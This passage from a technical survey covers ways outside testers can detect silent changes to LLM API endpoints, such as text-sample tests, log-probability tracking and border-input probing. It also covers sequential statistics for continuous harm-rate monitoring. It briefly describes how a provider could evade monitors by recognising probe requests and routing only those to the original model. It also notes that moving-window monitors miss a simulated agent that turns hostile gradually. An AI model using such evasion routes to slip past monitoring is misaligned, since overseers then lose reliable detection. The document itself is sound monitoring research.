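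The models also differed in more than version number. Hasan and Biswas compared text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Gemma grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over its four generations and began to accept images with Gemma 3, which Mitra suggests as a possible cause of the rise. Ford and colleagues' pairs include models of different sizes, and Qwen Omni and Qwen VL Plus come from different product lines. All three studies compare separate releases, which probably differ from each other more than versions of one model a few weeks apart do. It is still unclear how often small updates cause regressions of this size.

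The audit supports using the predecessor's rates as a first guess and planning the number of prompts around them. The comparison is still worth running, because Llama's over-refusal and Gemma's misinformation rate each changed between versions of the same model family. A tester who relied on the family's record would have missed these changes.

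## Detecting unannounced changes behind an API

Unlike a developer comparing two versions of a model, customers and outside testers often don't know that there are two. They use the model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), under a name that can stay the same when the model changes. A silent change is an unannounced change in the outputs of a provider's endpoint or product. Outsiders can't inspect the model's weights or server logs, so they can only send requests and check whether the answers still follow the same distribution as before.

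For a prompt $x$, let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the endpoint gave the answer $y$ at the time of the safety tests, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the probability that it does so today. The hypothesis to test is

$$P(y\mid x) = Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the test.}$$

If the model's weights are public, the tester can also run a trusted copy and use its answers as $P$. This tests whether the provider serves the advertised model. A mismatch doesn't mean the endpoint has changed, because it may have differed from the trusted copy since the first day.

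Checking for identical answers doesn't work as a way to detect model changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of the same open models, always choosing the most probable token. The outputs never matched exactly. Repeating a benchmark works better but soon becomes expensive. Chauvin and colleagues report that one project tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

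### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test that needs only text. The tester picks about 25 prompts and collects around ten answers to each from both sides, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers vary. The similarity $k(y,y')$ of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sides is

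$$D = E[k(y_P,y_P')] + E[k(y_Q,y_Q')] - 2\,E[k(y_P,y_Q)],$$

where $E$ is the average over pairs of answers. The first two terms compare answers from the same side, and the last compares answers across the two sides. (Statisticians call $D$ the maximum mean discrepancy.) If nothing has changed, answers from different dates resemble each other as much as answers from the same date, and $D$ is zero apart from noise.

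Suppose every answer is a single token. The endpoint used to answer "yes" and "no" equally often, and it now answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.5, two new ones with probability 0.82, and an old and a new one with probability 0.5. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

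A permutation test, like the one for comparing two versions, gives a p-value for this distance. Here the tester pools the old and new answers to each prompt and splits them into two groups at random, about a thousand times.

Counting only identical answers would be a stricter test, but with 50-token answers and ten samples there may be none to count. Counting matching tokens avoids this problem, but it compares each position separately, so it can miss changes in which tokens occur together. If a model switches from answering "AA" or "BB" with equal probability to answering "AB" or "BA" with equal probability, $D$ is exactly zero, even though none of the old answers can occur any more.

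In simulations with five open models, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that makes a model's text traceable. The test nearly always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%. It was weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B a little further on computer code, then tested it on prompts that asked it to continue Wikipedia articles. The test detected the training more than half the time after a single pass through the data. Training on code had changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles, so a safety tester may notice an update without knowing what it was for.

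### Tracking log-probabilities

A text answer shows which tokens the software picked, but not how probable the alternatives were. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, usually for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens.

Chauvin and colleagues use these in a method they call logprob tracking. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log-probabilities. The values vary slightly between identical requests because of the serving stack, so the tester repeats the request and averages. If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher. With $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_i'$ as the averages for token $i$ before and after, and $m$ tokens in all, the test statistic is

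$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar a_i'| .$$

A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Detecting a change from log-probabilities can take far fewer answers than detecting it from text. Suppose a token's average log-probability falls from −1.20 to −1.35, which lowers its probability from 30% to 26%. To detect this from text with 80% power and a two-sided test at 5%, the tester would need nearly 1,800 answers from each date. If the log-probability itself varies by only about 0.05 between requests, measuring it in ten answers from each date is plenty.

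To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 slightly altered copies of a model by training it for 1 to 512 further steps, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They scored detection methods by AUC, the probability that the statistic is higher when the original is compared with an altered copy than when it is compared with itself. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

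Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.92 across all the alterations, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.67. A small algebra benchmark reached 0.88, and its difference from 0.92 could be due to chance, but it cost more than 2,000 times as much as log-probability tracking. The advantage was clearest for small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas Model Equality Testing required half the weights to be removed.

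All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of training that uses less compute and restricts how the weights can change. One step of LoRA changed the model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. That change is small, but the weakness matters because LoRA is a common way to adjust a model's behaviour.

The larger problem is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive at any time. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

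### Watching prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that achieves much of the same sensitivity from text alone. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token of the answer.

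Suppose two tokens lead, and the model's score for the first exceeds its score for the second by a gap $g$. At temperature $T$, the software picks the first with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}} .$$

When the gap is zero, each token appears half the time at any temperature. If a tiny update raises the gap to 0.01, the first token's share at a temperature of 1 rises to only 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of answers is enough to detect the change.

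By the paper's general formula, the information in one answer about a small shift $\Delta$ in the gap between two tokens is $p(1-p)\Delta^2/T^2$. If the tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at a quarter, so the information grows without limit as the temperature $T$ falls. If one token is clearly ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $T^2$, so answers at low temperatures reveal almost nothing about the shift. Many testers use temperature zero with ordinary prompts, which makes their tests insensitive to small changes.

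Rounding and the variation between identical requests make exact ties fairly common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. B3IT looks for them by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. It then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. Later checks take three new answers to each of five border inputs.

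The simplest alarm rule is to look for any token that appears on one side but not the other. If $k$ tokens are equally probable, with $n_1$ reference answers and $n_2$ new ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_2}.$$

With two tied tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, this is 25%, the chance that three fair coin tosses all land the same way. Ten new answers reduce it to 0.2%. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far each token's share has moved and averaging over the five prompts.

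After a real change, the tester has to search for new border inputs, because one model's border inputs are hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for a different model. In the field trial, the search cost about half a cent per endpoint and found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial it also worked on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers. It failed completely on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first output token.

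The table compares the three methods. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | API must return | One round of sampling | Cost per year | AUC on small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 25 prompts, 50-token answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 prompt, 1 token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Text | 5 prompts, 3 short answers each | $2.20 | 0.90 |

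The B3IT figure comes from a later version of TinyChange with nine models and some even smaller changes, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable. On that version, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The table's figures for Model Equality Testing and log-probability tracking come from researchers who were promoting log-probability tracking, but the gap in cost is too large for that to matter much.

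### How often endpoints differ or change

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint's outputs with those of Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and an endpoint failed a test only if it differed from both. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated each test ten times and flagged an endpoint if it failed at least half of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

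They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test; according to the paper, the company did not know of the results before publication. These figures describe differences from a reference copy at one time, so they don't show how often an endpoint changes.

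Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to look for unannounced changes in 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending hourly requests for more than four months in 2025. A 5% significance threshold would have been too loose, because hourly tests of an unchanged endpoint would raise about 438 false alarms a year.

They used a much stricter rule instead. Every hour, they compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and above 1.0. The first condition prevents false alarms from endpoints that are always noisy, and the second excludes shifts that are statistically clear but small.

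An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, up or down. The field rule was therefore far less sensitive than the laboratory test and would probably have missed the small training changes in TinyChange. It also compared each day only with the day before, so it could miss a change that a provider spread evenly over several weeks.

The rule still found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints.

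| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints followed | Endpoint-years observed | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Four others | 3 | 17 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Released weights are fixed, but a provider can still change the precision, software or hardware used to run them. Open-weight models made up most of the sample, so the proportion overstates the contrast with closed models.

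The detection rule flagged no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of OpenAI data. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, if changes occur independently across endpoints. The detection rule could also have missed smaller changes. The result doesn't carry over to OpenAI's models on other services, since the same rule flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

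Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 alarms reflected real changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These replies weakly confirm that changes happen, but not that any particular alarm was right. At least one alarm was probably trivial. On a model served by Chutes, the names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

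The B3IT trial provides firmer evidence for a single case. It monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if the answers to border inputs stayed near the reference for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. One of them was Together AI's endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The company's changelog shows that on January 29, 2026 it began redirecting requests for that model to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. The change was documented, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name, with safety results for a model the endpoint no longer served.

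Two more of the eight were endpoints for the same DeepSeek model at other companies. Together AI had redirected its own endpoint for that model a few days earlier, so these two may have been redirected as well, but that is a guess.

Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate isn't evidence that changes became more common. If changes come at random, an endpoint has roughly a 65% chance of going six months without one at the lower rate and roughly a 30% chance at the higher rate. Rates vary widely enough between providers that a tester should prefer figures for the provider in question.

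*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider spread for a single model. The paper's system sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares these with a baseline. In November 2025, it monitored several companies' endpoints for the open model Kimi K2. The system raised no alarms for the endpoint run by Moonshot, which created the model, but raised one at almost every check of DeepInfra's.

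### Alarms without a change in the model

DeepInfra's alarms are hard to interpret. When a provider spreads requests over different machines and software, the distribution of its answers can vary constantly, even if nobody has decided to change anything. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell a change from permanent instability. In December 2025 they asked another provider, Parasail, about an alarm, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm had detected a real change, though presumably not one in the model's weights.

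When a tester compares an endpoint with a reference copy, ordinary differences in set-up cause the same difficulty. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check each token of an answer against what a trusted copy would have chosen. Software that samples tokens usually adds random noise to the model's scores and takes the highest total. If the provider and the tester use the same random seed, the noise is identical, and more than 98% of tokens match. Where they don't, the method records how far the provider's token fell short of the tester's:

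$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}),$$

where $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ its random noise, $T$ the temperature, $\hat t$ the tester's token and $t^*$ the provider's. The average of $\delta$ identified 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. A subtler change, lower precision only in the server's stored intermediate results, took thousands.

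The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Providers would also have to accept a random seed from the tester, except at temperature zero, where there is no noise to match. Karvonen and colleagues used temperature zero to check five companies' versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and SiliconFlow were close to the precision they advertised, and the other three diverged more. Two of these three used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. This matters for safety testing because a system prompt can change what a model refuses.

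Testers can reduce such alarms by deciding in advance which differences they will accept. Gao and colleagues did this by allowing two levels of precision. *API-TAIL* (2026) goes further and includes the legitimate ways of serving a model in the hypothesis of no change. On 26 honest endpoints, its false alarms stayed within the intended limit. But a test that accepts every difference in serving software would also accept the 16.6-point shift in Pape and colleagues' benchmark scores, which came from that software alone.

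### Changes without an alarm

Text-based tests can miss compression, probably the change a provider has most reason to make quietly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four open models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Compression also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard test of knowledge before compression and 77.8% after.

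Cai and colleagues also had less success with Model Equality Testing than its inventors did. Its power to detect 8-bit compression stayed below 20% for the smaller models they tried. It worked better for larger models, but a provider could defeat it by sending only a fifth of requests to the compressed version.

The choice of prompt explains part of the disagreement about compression. Suppose a provider sends a share $\epsilon$ of requests to another model, and each of those requests reveals the swap with probability $q$. To keep the chance of missing it below $\delta$, the tester needs about

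$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon\, q}$$

requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied this to a small model and its 4-bit version. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, $q$ was 0.42, and about 72 requests would catch a provider that swapped 10% of the traffic. With a prompt that allowed few, $q$ was 0.06, barely above the rate of false alarms, and the test was useless. The best prompt may also vary from model to model.

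More recent methods are better at detecting partial swaps. *API-TAIL* used a few hundred queries to detect a swap affecting 10% of requests. The queries cost cents, and scoring the answers locally took a few minutes of computing. Cai and colleagues' pessimism about detecting partial swaps from the outside therefore looks somewhat dated, at least for open models.

A provider that wants to deceive can still recognise the monitoring requests, which is easy if they consist of the letter "x" every hour, and send only those to the original model. It could also use the original model only at temperature zero. Varying the prompts makes deception harder. A stronger remedy is hardware that certifies which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that such hardware reduced a busy server's total throughput by under 3%, so the main obstacle is getting providers to agree to it.

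### Whether a cheap alarm can replace repeated safety tests

There is a respectable argument for relying on an hourly alarm that costs 14 cents a year instead of a safety test that takes thousands of runs. If the distribution of answers to every prompt is unchanged, so is every behaviour rate on those prompts, including rates nobody has thought to measure, and repeating the safety tests would only add noise. The experiments with code and with the letter "x" also suggest that a change to a model's weights seldom affects only one subject. An alarm on a harmless prompt can therefore warn of a change in how the model handles harmful ones, without the tester having to guess which behaviour will get worse.

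The argument fails in practice because no alarm checks every prompt. When an alarm stays silent, the tester has only found no large difference on a few harmless prompts, often in the first token alone. A harm rate could double from 1% to 2% with a change in only one of every hundred answers to harmful requests. Ruling out such a small difference for all behaviours at once would take at least as many runs as ruling it out for one. A tester who replaces the safety test with an alarm that needs fewer runs is therefore assuming that harmful changes also affect the answers to harmless prompts.

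That assumption is often reasonable for changes to the weights, but it is much weaker for changes around the model. If a provider removed a filter that blocks answers about weapons, or routed only medical questions to a cheaper model, the response to "x" would not change. Grok's altered system prompts reached users of the X platform, but a check of xAI's API might not have detected them. A general alarm can therefore miss a narrow change, as a pooled test can.

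An alarm also doesn't show whether the model has become more or less safe. The closest evidence is about accuracy. Among the endpoints that Gao and colleagues compared, the distance $D$ explained about 39% of the variance in differences in coding accuracy. Some pairs were far apart but equally accurate, mostly because both were bad at the task in different ways. Among Kübler and colleagues' compressed models, two versions had almost the same number of changed scores, but only one had lost accuracy. None of the field studies of endpoints reports harm rates from before and after an alarm, so the share of unannounced changes that affect safety is unknown.

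Chauvin and colleagues present log-probability tracking as a trigger for deeper investigation, which seems the right use. An alarm is a good reason to run the safety tests early, but the tests already planned are still worth running if there is no alarm.

Even an imperfect alarm can greatly shorten the time it takes to detect a harmful change. A tester who repeats the safety tests every quarter will catch a harmful change about 46 days after it happens, on average, if the tests always detect it. If a cheap alarm detects 80% of harmful changes within a day and prompts an immediate test, the average delay falls to about ten days. If the alarm detects only 20% of them, the average delay is still 37 days, because most changes go undetected until the next quarterly test.

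## Monitoring a model continuously without too many false alarms

When safety tests are run quarterly, a harmful change can go unnoticed for weeks. Running a few hundred safety tests every day can shorten this delay, but ordinary statistical tests raise too many false alarms when the results are checked that often.

Suppose a tester knows that a model's harm rate is 1% and gives it 200 prompts a day. The tester expects about two harmful answers a day and raises an alarm at five or more. The chance of a false alarm is about 5% on any one day, but the chance of at least one over 30 days is about 80%. The first false alarm comes after 19 days on average.

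Testing all the data so far, instead of each day's data alone, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop them. With an ordinary 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25% after 20 equal batches, and it keeps rising. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely on an unchanged model will eventually raise a false alarm.

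In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often a rolling 5% test, which Li describes as the industry default, raises false alarms. The test checked a moving window of recent scores after every new score. On streams of about 240 scores in which nothing changed, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

A tester could divide the 5% among all the planned tests, as with tests of many contexts. For a year of daily tests, that leaves 0.014% per day. This threshold is stricter than necessary if the tests share data, because their results are then highly correlated. The guarantee also covers only the planned year.

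### Two kinds of guarantee

An anytime-valid test has a false-alarm guarantee that holds however often the tester looks at the data. The guarantee usually limits the chance of any false alarm over the model's whole life to, say, 5%. This suits a regulator who would withdraw a model's approval after an alarm.

A team that monitors a product for years and investigates each alarm can accept a weaker guarantee, that false alarms will be rare, for example one per 10,000 runs on average. Statisticians call the average number of runs before a false alarm the average run length.

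A monitor can average many runs before a false alarm and still often raise one early. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm on the first run half of the time and otherwise waits for 20,000 runs has an average of about 10,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a class of methods called e-detectors limits early false alarms. If an e-detector has a guaranteed average of $b$ runs, the chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ runs is at most $t/b$. An e-detector set for 10,000 runs therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first 100.

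Either guarantee has to be weighed against the detection delay, the number of runs between a change and the alarm.

### An e-process for a harm rate

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, even if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the data.

To build one for a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 3%, the tester multiplies the evidence after every run by the probability of the result at 3%, divided by its probability at 1%. A harmful run multiplies the evidence by 0.03/0.01, or 3. Any other run multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the rate is still 1%, the expected multiplier is

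$$0.01\times 3 + 0.99\times\frac{0.97}{0.99} = 1 ,$$

so the evidence has no tendency to grow on average. At any rate below 1%, the expected multiplier is less than 1.

The tester raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. Three harmful answers in the first 17 runs are enough, as are four in the first 72 or five in the first 127. If the model's behaviour never changes, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality. This is because the expected value of the evidence is at most 1 if the tester stops as soon as it reaches 20. The evidence is at least 20 whenever there is an alarm, so the probability of an alarm can't exceed 1/20. The actual chance in this example is about 3.5%, which is below the limit because a harmful answer usually pushes the evidence somewhat past 20.

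If the rate is 3% from the start, detection takes about 260 runs on average. The logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.0132 per run on average and has to reach ln 20, or 3.0, which takes about 230 runs before allowing for the overshoot. The delays here are averages from standard approximations, and individual delays vary a lot, with a standard deviation of over 200 runs in this case. An ordinary single test of 260 runs, with the same known baseline, would miss the rise about 20% of the time, while the e-process will eventually detect it.

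The e-process works only for rises of roughly the size it assumes. If the true rate is below about 1.8%, the evidence shrinks on average, so a rise from 1% to 1.5% will probably never cause an alarm. A tester who doesn't know what size to expect can run several e-processes, for example for rates of 2%, 3% and 10%, and average them. The average is also an e-process. At worst, the e-process for 3% has to reach 60 on its own instead of 20, which takes about 80 more runs.

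Choosing the baseline rate takes more care than choosing the alternative. Ten harmful answers in 1,000 earlier runs suggest a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval goes from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the baseline is set at 1% but the true rate was 1.3% all along, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of the intended 5%. If the true rate was 1.8%, the chance is over 90%. A cautious tester would therefore set the baseline near the top of the interval and accept that the monitor won't detect small rises. Li similarly lets scores, which range from 0 to 1, fall 0.05 below their usual average before the monitor counts the fall as evidence of a change.

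### Confidence sequences

A tester who wants an estimate of the rate as well as an alarm can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only at a single time the tester chose in advance.

The tester can build a confidence sequence from e-processes by running one for every possible baseline rate and keeping the rates whose evidence has never reached 20. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, also give ready-made formulas. For the average of $t$ yes-or-no results, the simplest one amounts to

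$$\hat p_t \;\pm\; 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\,\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{t}} .$$

With 10,000 runs and an $\alpha$ of 5%, this is ±2.1 percentage points. That is too wide to be useful for a harm rate of 1%, where the ordinary interval is about ±0.2 points. It is so wide because the formula allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have, which occurs at a rate of 50%, and a rare behaviour has far less. Howard and colleagues don't recommend their simple formula unless simplicity is vital, and they also derive versions that adapt to the observed variance. Their best intervals for the simplest kind of data are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones, which seems acceptable in exchange for being able to look at any time.

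A serious weakness of using a confidence sequence for an average as an alarm is that it covers the average since monitoring began, so earlier runs can mask a recent change. If the rate rises from 1% to 3% after 2,000 runs, the average is still only about 1.7% after another 1,000.

### How a good record delays the alarm

The e-process has the same weakness. While the rate is 1%, the logarithm of the evidence falls by about 0.0092 per run. After 2,000 runs, the evidence has shrunk from 1 to about one hundred-millionth (a logarithm near −18). If the rate then rises to 3%, the evidence has to recover from this low before it can trigger an alarm, so the alarm takes about 1,660 runs instead of 260. At 200 runs a day, a change after ten days at 1% would go unnoticed for more than eight days.

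Each quiet run adds about 0.7 runs to the delay, so after 10,000 quiet runs the delay is over 7,000 runs. The delay grows because the e-process pools results over time. It tests whether the rate has been 3% since the beginning, and the early runs are strong evidence that it hasn't been.

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method from factory quality control in the 1950s, solves this by never letting the evidence start a new run below 1. If $L_n$ is the multiplier for run $n$, then

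$$M_n = L_n \times \max(M_{n-1},\,1).$$

The result is the largest value among all the e-processes the tester could have started, one at each run so far. The evidence for a change therefore builds from at least 1, however long the model has behaved well.

However, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a limit on how often this happens on average. An e-detector starts at 0, and without a change, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of runs up to then. If the alarm goes off when the e-detector reaches $b$, its value at that point is at least $b$, so the expected number of runs before a false alarm is also at least $b$. CUSUM is an e-detector, so a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 runs between false alarms.

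With that threshold, CUSUM takes at most about 650 runs on average to detect the rise to 3%, however many quiet runs came before. But the threshold is much stricter than it needs to be, since the true average between false alarms is about 1.5 million runs. Shin and colleagues warn that the general threshold may be very conservative for CUSUM. If the baseline is exactly 1%, a threshold of about 70 gives 10,000 runs between false alarms and cuts the delay to about 280. This calibrated threshold depends on an accurate baseline, however. If the true baseline were 1.3%, false alarms would come about every 3,200 runs.

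The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the e-processes from all starting points instead of taking the largest:

$$M_n = L_n \times (M_{n-1} + 1).$$

This is also an e-detector, and its average time between false alarms is much closer to the guaranteed minimum. With a threshold of 10,000, it averages about 14,000 runs between false alarms, and the delay is at most about 350 runs. Shin and colleagues recommend it over CUSUM when nobody can calibrate the threshold, because it is never slower at the same threshold.

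| Monitor | Alarm at | False alarms if nothing changes | Average delay after 2,000 quiet runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily count | 5 in 200 | One per 3,900 runs | 280 runs |
| Single e-process | 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 1,660 runs |
| CUSUM, guaranteed threshold | 10,000 | One per 1.5 million runs | Up to 650 runs |
| CUSUM, calibrated threshold | 70 | One per 10,000 runs | Up to 280 runs |
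| Shiryaev–Roberts | 10,000 | One per 14,000 runs | Up to 350 runs |

The daily count detects this large rise as quickly as the calibrated CUSUM, but with more than twice as many false alarms. It is weaker at detecting smaller rises because it resets at midnight and so doesn't combine evidence across days.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and adds little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. A threshold ten times as high adds only about 175 runs. At 200 runs a day, a team that wants no more than one false alarm a year on average needs a threshold of 73,000. With that threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts would detect the rise to 3% in about 500 runs, or two and a half days.

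### Restarts and sliding windows

A regulator may need to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm and still want to detect changes quickly. Restarting the e-process at 1 every month doesn't achieve both, because each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one over 12 restarts can be 46%.

The tester can instead start a new e-process at regular intervals, say every 500 runs, with the $k$-th starting at $1/(k(k+1))$ rather than 1. These starting values (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) never add up to more than 1, so if the alarm is raised when the sum of all the e-processes reaches 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%. If the rate rises after 2,000 runs, just as the fifth e-process starts at 1/30, the alarm comes about 520 runs later, compared with 1,660 for the single e-process. A change that falls between two starts can take up to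 about 730 runs to detect.

The delay still grows with time, but slowly. After 100,000 quiet runs it is a little over 1,000 runs, while the single e-process would need about 70,000. Shin and colleagues point out that limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm usually causes some growth of this kind.

Sliding windows, which use only the latest runs, are another common way to discard old evidence. Their length is hard to choose because, as Shin and colleagues note, the best length depends on the size of the change, which the tester doesn't know. A window of 200 runs is long enough to show a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 3%, but a rise to 1.5% adds only one harmful answer on average. A window of 5,000 runs can show the smaller rise but dilutes a large, sudden one with older runs. A window also doesn't correct for repeated testing, so the tester still has to set the alarm threshold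 for the whole period of monitoring.

### When the baseline moves too

Some monitors compare recent results with a baseline that they keep updating. This avoids alarms about harmless long-term trends, but it can also miss a harmful change that is slow enough, because the baseline shifts with it.

For example, suppose the harm rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 1% to 3% over 20 weeks. The tester runs 1,000 prompts a week and compares each week with the average of the previous four. The expected difference is always about 0.25 points, but its standard error is about 0.5 points in the middle of the rise, so no week looks unusual. The last week's rate, however, would be almost four standard errors above the original 1%.

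Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found both problems in simulated groups of AI agents that learned from one another. Limits based on an initial period triggered repeated alarms as the agents learned normally. Limits based on a moving window avoided these and caught an agent that suddenly turned hostile, but often missed one that turned hostile gradually. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

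For a fixed set of safety prompts, there is little reason to move the baseline from where it was when the model passed its tests, because the right answer to a request for help with a weapon doesn't change from month to month. Live traffic is harder to monitor because the inputs shift, but a tester could keep a fixed baseline for each type of request and adjust only for changes in the mix of requests.

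### An auditing test that learns what to look for

The e-process for a harm rate needs a yes-or-no result, a known baseline and a guess at the size of the change. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces all three with a direct comparison of two models. The test sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

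A small neural network $\phi$ then turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. With $b$ as the original model's score and $b'$ as the current model's, the test multiplies the evidence by the betting score

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}} .$$

After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far to find the difference that would have made the evidence grow fastest. The test then applies the network to a batch it has not trained on. If the two models behave alike, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ are equal on average, so no choice of $\phi$ can make the expected multiplier exceed 1. The test raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence reaches 20, as before.

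Suppose the network has learned that the current model is more toxic than the original, and that it assigns toxic answers a score of −0.4 and all others a score of 0. A prompt multiplies the evidence by 1.4 if only the current model gives a toxic answer, and by 0.6 if only the original does. If both answers are toxic, or neither is, the evidence stays the same.

The number $\epsilon$ is the tolerance for harmless change. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the largest average difference between $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ that any network of this kind could produce. Dividing by $e^\epsilon$ cancels the growth from any distance up to $\epsilon$, because $(1+\epsilon)/e^\epsilon$ is never more than 1. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ tests for any change at all.

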